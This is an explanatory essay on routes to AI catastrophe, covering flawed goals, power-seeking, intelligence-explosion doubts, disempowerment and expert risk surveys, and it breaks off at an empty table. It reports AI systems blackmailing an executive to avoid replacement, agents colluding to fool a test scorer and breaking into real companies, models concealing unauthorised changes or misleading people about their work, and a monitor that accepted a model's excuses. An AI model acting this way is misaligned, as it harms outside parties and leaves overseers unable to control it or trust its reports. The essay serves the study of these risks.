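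Instructions in plain language can have similar gaps. Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on web pages. The model found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a made-up tip, which a spam filter caught before it reached the investigation. The instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026).

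A flawed goal can look sound until a system pursues it hard. Imagine that a clinic rewards its scheduling software for the number of patients seen in an eight-hour day. The first five minutes of each appointment go on greetings and paperwork, so the benefit to a patient from an appointment of t minutes is 1 − 5/t. The total benefit is then

(480/t) × (1 − 5/t).

With 20-minute appointments, the clinic sees 24 patients and the total benefit is 18. If the software cuts appointments to ten minutes, the clinic sees 48 patients and the benefit rises to 24, so the reward seems to be working. If the software then cuts them to five minutes, the clinic sees 96 patients and helps none of them. Weaker software might never have found the five-minute schedule, so improving the software made the flaw in its goal more harmful.

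### Goals that a system learns wrongly

Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded a program for reaching a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the right. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in training, and the program had learned to go right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

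The program could still avoid obstacles, so the researchers could say that it had learned the wrong goal and not simply failed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes a researcher who points out that the difference can be hard to tell in more complicated systems. For example, language models often agree with their users regardless of the facts. Training that rewarded answers people liked may have taught the models to please, or they may just be bad at judging when a user is wrong.

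It is also hard to confirm that training has removed a wrong goal. In one simulation, researchers gave AI agents access to a fictional company's emails and threatened to replace the agents. Exame reports that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of a version that left it few alternatives. Several later Claude models never attempted blackmail, but Anthropic warned that they might have known about the test. Training may have removed the behaviour, or only taught the models how to act in that scenario.

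In later simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs of one research task and concealed them in 11. The researchers chose scenarios likely to expose failures, so these figures do not measure how often such behaviour happens in ordinary work.

### Why many different goals could lead to power-seeking

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give a capable system some of the same intermediate aims. Swoboda and colleagues list these as staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving the system's own abilities and keeping its goals unchanged. A system with the goal of curing malaria and one with the goal of winning at chess can both use more computing power, and neither can achieve its goal if people switch it off. This convergence would make wrong goals more worrying than if each led to its own small accident.

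A reason to avoid shutdown is not always a good enough reason to resist it. Let s be the chance that people will shut a system down if it cooperates, and q the chance that an attempt to prevent this would succeed. If a failed attempt means certain shutdown, a system that cares only about its goal does better by resisting when

q > 1 − s.

If an AI system that cooperates has a 20% chance of being shut down, resisting is the better choice for it only if resistance works more than 80% of the time. A weak system would therefore cooperate even if its goal were terrible, and it might stop once it became more capable. This makes good behaviour in today's systems weaker evidence about future ones than it seems.

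An AI pursuing a goal may have no reason to resist being switched off if it also values obeying people, or if it will finish its task before anyone switches it off. Instrumental convergence is therefore a pressure that designers have to counteract, but it doesn't prove that every AI will seek power. The 2023 evidence review judged the theoretical case relatively strong but the empirical evidence weak. It found some demonstrations in toy environments but no convincing case in the real world.

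### What the paperclip maximiser requires

Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the best-known example of runaway optimisation. Someone tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth, including the people on it, into paperclips and paperclip factories. It kills people because their atoms are useful and they might switch it off, not out of malice. Bostrom offered this as a thought experiment, not a forecast, and it depends on several assumptions.

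The AI has to make long plans for changing the world and carry them out. Existing agents do this on a small scale, and the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch.

For an AI to run away in this sense, its goal must also have no natural end. An AI built to make a thousand paperclips could make them and stop, although Bostrom argues that it might keep acquiring resources to check its count, because it could never be completely certain of it. A designer could ask for 99% certainty instead, but would still have to make sure that the system learned that goal and not a similar one without a limit.

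In the paperclip thought experiment, nothing else the AI values can outweigh making paperclips. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. But an AI could understand those values perfectly without acting on them, as a confidence trickster understands honesty. Still, companies now train language models on vast amounts of human writing and reward them for considerate behaviour, so they are unlikely to produce a system that cares only about paperclips. A system that cares about people, but not quite enough to give up on a task, is more plausible.

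The AI must then be able to overcome everyone who objects. It would need mines, factories and electricity, and either a decisive strategic advantage over governments or the help of people who didn't realise what it was doing. It must also do this before anyone corrects it, either by advancing too quickly for them to respond or by hiding its aims.

A literal paperclip catastrophe is improbable because it needs all of these conditions together. People could lose control without all of them being met, if many systems with moderately wrong goals gradually acquired power that people couldn't take back.

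### Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the most careful version of the argument. He distinguishes power-seeking AI from other dangerous technology because it would oppose people's efforts to contain it. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. He divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

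| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how it could gain power over people | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems without unintended power-seeking than to build flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
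| Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 5%, a figure Carlsmith called highly unstable. Changing the fifth premise from 40% to 5% would lower the result to 0.6%, while setting both the third and fifth to 80% would raise it to 21%. By May 2022 he had increased his overall estimate to more than 10%.

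Rivalry most directly affects the second premise, since a company or an army that expects its competitors to use such systems has a strong incentive to use them too. It also affects the fourth, because people in a hurry are more likely to deploy a flawed system.

The third premise is one of the two weakest. Carlsmith acknowledges that developers can shape an AI's training in ways that have no parallel in human evolution. Developers have also reduced several kinds of bad behaviour after finding them, but they can only train against failures they know about. The premise is most credible if flawed systems work well nearly all the time, because a company would then have little commercial reason to withhold them.

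The fifth premise is the other weak one. A trillion dollars of damage would alarm every government, and people could switch systems off, pass laws and change how they train AI. Swoboda and colleagues call a popular version of this objection the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The objection is persuasive for failures that people can see and reverse, but less so if the systems have learned when to cooperate, or if hospitals, banks and armies depend on them so heavily that switching them off would itself be a disaster.

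### Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion

The chance to correct mistakes depends partly on how fast AI improves. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would design successively better AI systems until they far surpassed humans. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents, but they name the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) as perhaps one of the two strongest arguments against such an explosion.

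The disagreement is over whether each doubling of AI capability speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next doubling. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast but the next doubling 1.5 times as hard. Later doublings then take 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and any number of doublings takes less than four years in total. If each doubling is instead three times as hard as the last, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and there is no explosion.

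Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But that increase was spread over about twenty doublings, so each took only about 15% more research than the one before, which would still allow an explosion in the calculation above.

Thorstad's point about the benefits of extra computing power is stronger. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady improvements in performance. Doubling a chip's density doesn't make an AI twice as good at research. He also expects bottlenecks. If a fifth of research time goes on experiments that AI can't shorten, even infinitely fast thinking would make research only five times as fast.

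Recent evidence counts somewhat against confidently ruling out runaway AI improvement. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Faster research could still run into the limits Thorstad describes.

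Thorstad's argument weakens the paperclip maximiser scenario, which needs a sudden leap, more than it weakens Carlsmith's case. Carlsmith says he relies less than others on recursive self-improvement or on one actor dominating the world. Slower progress would make his fifth premise less likely, since people would have more time to react, but it would barely affect the third.

Thorstad has also argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes and helps companies look responsible. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for one part of this distraction argument, the claim that such talk caused the boom in AI investment. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Even if warnings of extinction do distract from other harms, they could still be true.

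### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of their ability to exploit security weaknesses. It meant to isolate them from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated anyway. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents reached private database records and code and shared them with one another.

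Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. These agents had found the answers by other means within hours, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that checked this, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

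The incident was partly an organisational failure. The people who built the test estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit as intended. OpenAI also had a warning on 4 July, when earlier agents caused an outage by misusing an internal system. It paused some tests, replaced the system and restarted on 7 July, but agents were communicating again by the next day.

But it was also misalignment, because the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because it seemed likely to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Perhaps training had taught them to value a passing score over solving the task, which would be goal misgeneralisation. The inquiry could not settle this, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training.

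The agents sought access and collaborators because these helped with their goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. They showed less concern for their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt at the test but give the others useful information.

The findings contain no evidence that the agents wanted to hurt anyone or could have resisted correction for long. On 12 July a large share of them stopped at once, apparently because an outside process had ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some agents that lost access waited or told the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications, but where the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the scorer, not people.

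These reassuring findings are provisional. The inquiry didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part, to read the transcripts, and said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### The breaches at Anthropic

Each of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

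Anthropic at first judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company had told them they were. In September, Anthropic revised that judgment and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with different evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about harm.

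An incident during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to blame on a misconfiguration, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Kumari recounts in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in one of these runs the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. The attempt failed. When Anthropic replayed the run from a point before the attack, Mythos 5 attacked 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

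| Incident | Harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Agents reached private data and code | Both: faulty tasks and weak isolation, but the agents knew the attack was out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Loss of a company's credentials and data | Both, but mainly misconfiguration: the model assumed that it had permission |
| Claude Mythos 5, harmful software | Code ran on 15 systems, and the model entered a company's database | Both: internet access was a mistake, but the model disregarded strong evidence that it was real |
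| Anthropic's research model | Break-in at one company | Both, but mainly misconfiguration: the model eventually stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, found later | Break-ins at outside organisations | Misconfiguration, and probably misalignment, which Anthropic has examined only briefly |
| Claude Mythos 5, AISI test | Failed attack on a real software project, and effects on other real people and organisations | Misalignment: the internet access was intentional |

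Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight in the four incidents it assessed in September. The models were following an instruction to attack something and went too far, which is quite different from an AI choosing to harm people.

The evidence about correction is more mixed. The package registry's security systems removed the harmful software after about an hour. But when Anthropic tested a newer monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real and raised no alarm. An AI could escape correction in this way without trying to deceive anyone.

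### How large the developers think the risk is

The most detailed published assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August 2026, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In controlled tests, its model Mythos 5 had misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent.

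Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on four claims: that the company's models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that it would very probably have detected severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably stop much of what remained. The report concedes that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

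These claims depend on tests being able to find misalignment. In September, less than a month after publishing the report, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the July incidents. In a simulation of one of those incidents, its newest models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

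METR provided a limited outside check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

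OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests suggests that it considered the risk from at least one model too high for release.

METR also ran a pilot assessment, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), of whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developer's permission. According to a machine-generated summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the main finding was that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but not make them hard to shut down. The events at Hugging Face four months later fit that description, since the agents lost access once the company revoked their credentials. The pilot covered agents from early 2026, and companies have since built more capable ones.

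## How the pathways compare and how they combine

Most accidents end once people find and repair the fault, although a misaligned system may resist repair. People who cause harm deliberately want it to succeed, so they may try again. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face lost their access within days, but criminals would probably have come back by another route.

### Deliberate harm and accident on five points

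| | Deliberate harm | Accident, including misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act wrongly | Someone who wants to do harm and can get the technology | Nobody needs to want harm, and one careless developer may be enough |
| How large the harm could be | From one fraud to billions of deaths, or a permanent dictatorship | From one car crash to human extinction |
| Whether people could recover | Usually, but not from extinction or a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow | Usually, but perhaps never from a complete loss of control |
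| Direct evidence | Plenty for fraud, cyberattacks and weapons, none for a global catastrophe | Plenty for crashes and some for break-ins by AI agents, none for a lasting loss of control |
| Which remedies work | Limits on access, better defences, deterrence, arms control | Testing, alignment research, monitoring, more time before release |

In 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, so what it lacked was probably skill, which AI could supply. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people can create new pathogens. If one person in a million would use that ability for mass murder, the expected number of murderers would be 0.03 among those 30,000 people, but three if AI gave the ability to three million.

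A single group's mistake can also cause an accident. Suppose 20 laboratories could each release a dangerous system, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 64%. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious group decides for everyone.

Motives put some limit on deliberate harm. Most attackers want money, territory or power, which would be of little use to them if everybody died. A misaligned superintelligence like the paperclip maximiser would have no such reason to stop.

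Direct evidence can't show which kind of catastrophe is more likely, because neither has happened, but it does show that they need different remedies. The threat of retaliation may restrain a government, but it doesn't prevent software faults. Testing can find those faults, but a weapon that passes every test is also more useful to an aggressor.

### Why rivalry's share of the risk depends on the counting

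Rivalry has no column in the table because it contributes to both kinds of harm. The invented example below shows how large its contribution could be. "Solving alignment" means finding out how to prevent misalignment. The figures are percentage points of catastrophe risk.

| | From deliberate harm | From accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry, alignment unsolved | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| No rivalry, alignment unsolved | 1 | 3 | 4 |
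| Rivalry, alignment solved | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No rivalry, alignment solved | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the top row, accident is the larger danger, at 6 of the 10 points. Removing rivalry would also lower the total by 6 points, 3 from each kind of harm. It can therefore be true both that accidents are the main danger and that rivalry is responsible for most of the total.

Both statements can be true under a distinction the philosopher Toby Ord draws in *The Precipice* (2020) between existential risks and existential risk factors. A risk is a way for the catastrophe to happen, while a risk factor makes such catastrophes more likely. The size of a risk factor is how much the total risk would fall if the factor were as low as it could be. The idea comes from public health, where lung cancer is a cause of death and smoking is a risk factor. In the example, deliberate harm and accident are risks that add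 up to 10, and rivalry is a risk factor of size 6.

The 6 points removed by ending rivalry also depend on what else has changed. If researchers solved alignment first, the total would fall from 10 points to 5, and ending rivalry would then remove only 3.5. The separate effects of ending rivalry (6 points) and solving alignment (5 points) add up to 11, more than the total of 10, because some accidents need both a misaligned system and a developer in a hurry. Either remedy would prevent these accidents, so adding the two effects counts them twice.

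A risk factor can contribute the most to a danger without being the best one to work on. Nobody can abolish rivalry altogether. If the best available treaty removed half of rivalry's effect, it would be worth 3 points in this example, which is a large benefit but smaller than that of solving alignment.

### The case for putting misalignment first

A war usually leaves survivors on both sides, and even a defeated country may recover. If a misaligned superintelligence took control, there might be nobody left who could reverse it. Misalignment could therefore deserve more attention than war even if war were much more likely.

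Suppose a great war has a 20% chance of happening and a 2% chance of permanently ruining humanity if it does. Suppose also that a takeover by misaligned AI has a 5% chance of happening and a 50% chance of causing permanent ruin if it does. War then adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk of permanent ruin, and misalignment adds 2.5. With these invented figures, the chance of an AI takeover would have to fall below 0.8% before war became the greater risk of permanent ruin.

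History partly supports the premise that people recover from enormous losses. Hendrycks and colleagues put the toll of the Black Death at 200 million, which they equate to four billion deaths today, and the societies it struck eventually recovered. But those societies didn't depend on electricity or global supply chains. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Some people would survive, but nobody knows how well they could rebuild.

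The premise is weaker for deliberate harm that uses advanced AI, such as the permanent totalitarian rule that Aschenbrenner feared. Hendrycks and colleagues also count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. In that case, the argument supports working on any irreversible harm, intended or not.

The argument also depends on a loss of control being both permanent and bad. People could reverse many partial failures by switching systems off, as they have so far. For a complete loss of control, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare misaligned AGI to superintelligent aliens heading for Earth that could enslave or destroy humanity. Their arrival would be far too dangerous even if nobody could predict what they wanted. Humans need very particular conditions to flourish, so most goals that ignore human interests would be bad for them. This is a good reason to avoid building such a system,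 but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one.

### The case for putting rivalry first

The opposite case is that alignment research takes time, and developers who weren't afraid of losing to each other could wait until they knew how to control a system before they built it. Reducing rivalry would also reduce deliberate harm, because there would be fewer weapons and less reason to use them.

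The argument assumes that developers hurry because of rivalry, but they may hurry even without competition if they think the danger is small, as in Gan's model, or if they expect AI to cure diseases.

Researchers also have to spend the extra time on safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite counts in which safety makes up at most about 2% of publications on AI. If that share stayed the same, most of the research in an extra year would be on other topics. Some alignment problems may also appear only in more capable systems, and researchers can't study those during a long pause. But delay has value even if alignment is impossible, because it gives people longer to find that out before anyone builds a superintelligence.

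The weakest premise is that people can reduce rivalry enough. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could afford to train a leading model today, so an agreement between the biggest developers would still gain time, but only until others caught up.

Rivalry could also end because one developer won. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) tells a deliberately optimistic story in which a laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to compete. Everything goes well because its researchers are careful and incorruptible, which Hendrycks thinks highly improbable. A monopoly would remove the reason to hurry but also any outside check on the winner, so a good outcome would depend on the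 winner having researchers like these.

The case for worrying about misalignment is stronger on what is at stake, while the case for worrying about rivalry is stronger on why people might fail to prevent the harm. Work on each problem also depends on work on the other. An alignment method that adds six months to development is of little use if no developer will wait that long. A pause of that length would also achieve little unless people used the time to work on alignment.

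### When obedient AI makes deliberate harm easier

The example with 10 points of risk assumed that solving alignment would leave the risk of deliberate harm unchanged. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that solving alignment might increase that risk. A dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AGI that doesn't reliably follow instructions, but one that does will help with whatever its owner wants, including conquering everyone else.

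The drone that mistook farm workers for soldiers shows the problem on a small scale. Training the drone to follow its commander's intentions more closely would have saved the workers, because the army didn't want to kill them. The same training would also help an army kill farm workers if it wanted to.

In the invented figures, solving alignment cuts accident risk from 6 points to 1. If it also raised the risk of deliberate harm from 4 points to 7, the total would fall from 10 to 8 instead of to 5. If deliberate harm rose above 9 points, solving alignment would increase the total risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't claim that this would happen. They say that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always increases misuse, depending on the size of the two effects.

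If an AGI is aligned only with its owners, everyone else has reason to fear it. But if it gives weight to the interests of every being that matters morally, there are no outsiders for it to harm on the group's behalf. Making AI obedient therefore doesn't necessarily increase misuse.

In practice, however, people can change whom an AI serves. Developers use human ratings to train models to be helpful and honest, and to refuse dangerous requests. Someone with full access to a model can use the same training methods to give it worse goals, and a small amount of further training can undo its refusals. In constitutional AI, a model supplies the ratings instead of people. The 2022 paper that introduced the method acknowledged that this makes training "pernicious systems" easier.

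Even the ability to correct an AI has a drawback. An AGI that keeps the goals its owners had when they trained it may come into conflict with them when they change their minds, but if it adopts whatever goals they have at the moment, a general who seizes power can turn it to a new purpose.

The trade-off is clearest when an attacker has a powerful system but can't control it. It matters less when the attacker needs only one correct answer, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. A partly aligned system might be helpful enough to give that answer and still be likely to seize power later. Alignment work would then have increased the risk of misuse without removing the risk of a takeover.

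Some technical measures may avoid the trade-off. Training a system to behave the same way under unusual conditions can make it harder to trick without directly giving anyone finer control over its goals. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that this training could also make a badly chosen goal harder to change.

They have more hope for what they call "uniform improvements", mostly changes in law and institutions that lower both risks. Examples are independent risk assessments before release, liability for harm, and rules that require companies to identify their customers. An assessor can check in the same inspection whether a model shows signs of misalignment and whether it helps users with weapons. Publishing a model's parameters is a less certain case because it helps independent safety researchers and spreads power more widely, but also lets anyone remove the safeguards.

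Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also expect both risks to fall if race dynamics ease. This is likely if the competitors agree to slow down together, but less likely if the race eases because one of them is far ahead, since the leader would have more time for alignment but also more power to misuse the result.

Rivalry also affects which kind of alignment developers choose. A company earns more from an AI that does what its customers ask than from one that often refuses. Armies have even less use for refusals. The US Defense Department, for example, insisted on being able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Competition therefore favours obedience to the owner over concern for everyone else, and obedience is the form of alignment that most increases deliberate harm.

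### Whether competition selects for selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that people may have less influence over what AI is like than they expect, because the systems that spread will be those that compete best. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI development can meet all three conditions, since companies build different systems, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest.

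His argument has two premises. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and it tends to favour selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. It wouldn't be enough for some developers to build safe systems, because less scrupulous systems could outcompete them.

In one of his examples, a company tells its AI agents not to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and they can also break the law when that gives them an advantage. If such agents start with 1% of the market, and the ratio of their share to the law-abiding agents' share grows by 10% with each new version, they would have half the market after about 48 versions, or four years at one version a month.

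Hendrycks expects people to give AI systems more control gradually. In his scenario, managers check an AI's decisions at first, find nothing to correct for months and then stop checking to save money. Later they give it broader tasks, such as running an advertising campaign, along with access to a bank account and the power to hire staff. If AI systems also design their successors, people lose much of their influence over the next generation of AI.

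The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that selection doesn't usually work this way when somebody is directing it. Wolves evolved to look after themselves, but people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, the abstract of a talk, Boudry applies the comparison to AI and argues that even a highly competitive race is unlikely to make it selfish. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive. On this view, the danger is that a flattering AI that always agrees with its users may confirm unrealistic or unhealthy beliefs.

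In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry accepts that selection works on software as well as on living things and can produce selfish, aggressive creatures. He argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the result depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. His disagreement with Hendrycks is therefore largely about whether people will keep that control.

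In the market example, they could do so by making law-breaking expensive. If fines and lost customers cost the unscrupulous agents more than they gained from cheating, their share would shrink with every version. This works only if people notice the cheating. A breeder can see that a dog bites, but a company may not know that its AI conceals mistakes, and selecting for satisfied customers could reward the concealment.

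Domesticating AI as people domesticated dogs could prevent a loss of control and still allow plenty of deliberate harm. People have bred dogs to guard and fight, and a good guard dog obeys its owner and attacks strangers. Armies and companies in a race may likewise select AI that serves them well and harms their competitors. Hendrycks's conclusion about selfish AI is plausible only if people stop directing how AI develops, but competition can produce dangerous AI while people are still directing it.

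### How people could gradually lose control

People could also lose control without an attack and without any AI system disobeying its owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments may hand one decision after another to AI because those that refuse fall behind competitors. Each choice makes sense to the people who make it, but together they would leave humanity with little influence.

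Suppose two insurers each have revenue of $100 million and costs of $95 million, including $4 million for staff who check the decisions of an AI system. One insurer dismisses its checkers and lowers its prices by 3%. The other matches the price but keeps its staff. If both insurers sell as many policies as before, the first insurer's profit rises from $5 million to $6 million, while the second's falls to $2 million. If prices fall by the same amount again, the first still makes $3 million, but the second loses $1 million and has to dismiss its checkers too or go out of business. States face similar pressure, as in the example of the two armies that kept shortening their checks on targets.

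Kulveit and colleagues think this would matter more than earlier automation, since economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out the law. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order, and a strike can stop a factory. If AI did most of this work, people could still vote but would lose much of their other leverage. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as a warning.

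In the milder outcome, people become richer but have less and less say over what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar route from lost jobs to unmet basic needs. It classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, but as involving many agents and not caused by any single event. Better testing of each system would therefore do little to prevent it.

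One objection is that voters would tax the AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. That danger is real, though they may overstate it. Pensioners in many democracies rely on state payments and remain politically powerful because they vote. But their governments still need other people to work and fight, so their position may not show what would happen if a government needed nobody.

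Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the advantages at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include how one loss of influence leads to another but leave out the strikes, protests and laws that might reverse it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Jedlička expects serious social conflict before AI could quietly take over, perhaps caused merely by people's expectation that it will.

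The events of 2026 partly support him, since employees, executives and governments reacted to the danger while they could still do something about it. His objection is weaker for competition between states, because citizens who can force their own government to keep humans in charge can't force a foreign government to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Dafoe's argument that people are free to make uncompetitive choices for a time, but economic and military competition limits the outcome in the long run.

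Resistance to disempowerment wouldn't necessarily make the world safer. A government with automated police might crush the resistance, which would turn an unplanned loss of power into deliberate harm.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of some of them and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because every limit reduces profit and so creates a reason to evade it. In the insurance example, a law that required both companies to keep their checkers would remove the pressure at home. It wouldn't help against a foreign insurer not subject to such a law, unless the government also kept that insurer out or reached an agreement with its country.

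### How one danger can lead to another

Gradual dependence on AI could make a sudden loss of control more likely. For example, a hospital that has dismissed the staff who planned its treatments might keep using an AI system even after its managers have good reason to distrust it.

Deliberate harm can also increase the risk of accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a severe attack could destabilise society and make other catastrophes more likely. For example, after an AI-assisted attack on its power grid, a government might rush untested defences into service, and an accident in those defences could look like a counterattack.

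Rivalry can even undo a successful correction. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a misaligned superintelligence could send copies of its code to foreign governments, with instructions for running it and a promise of world domination. Even if its developer detected the problem and shut down every computer under its control, a government losing the race might run its copy despite the danger, because it had more to gain.

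## Which risks experts rank as largest

In the most detailed recent comparison of AI risks, experts judged rivalry and misalignment about equally likely to lead to a catastrophe, and weapons and cyberattacks somewhat more likely. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

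The experts estimated how much harm each risk in their own field would do over the next five years by dividing 100 points among five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). In terms of deaths, level 3 meant 1 to 99, level 4 up to a million, and level 5 more than a million. They scored each risk twice, once for "business as usual", with no additional precautions against AI risks, and once for a future in which governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective precautions.

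| Risk | Experts in the field | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
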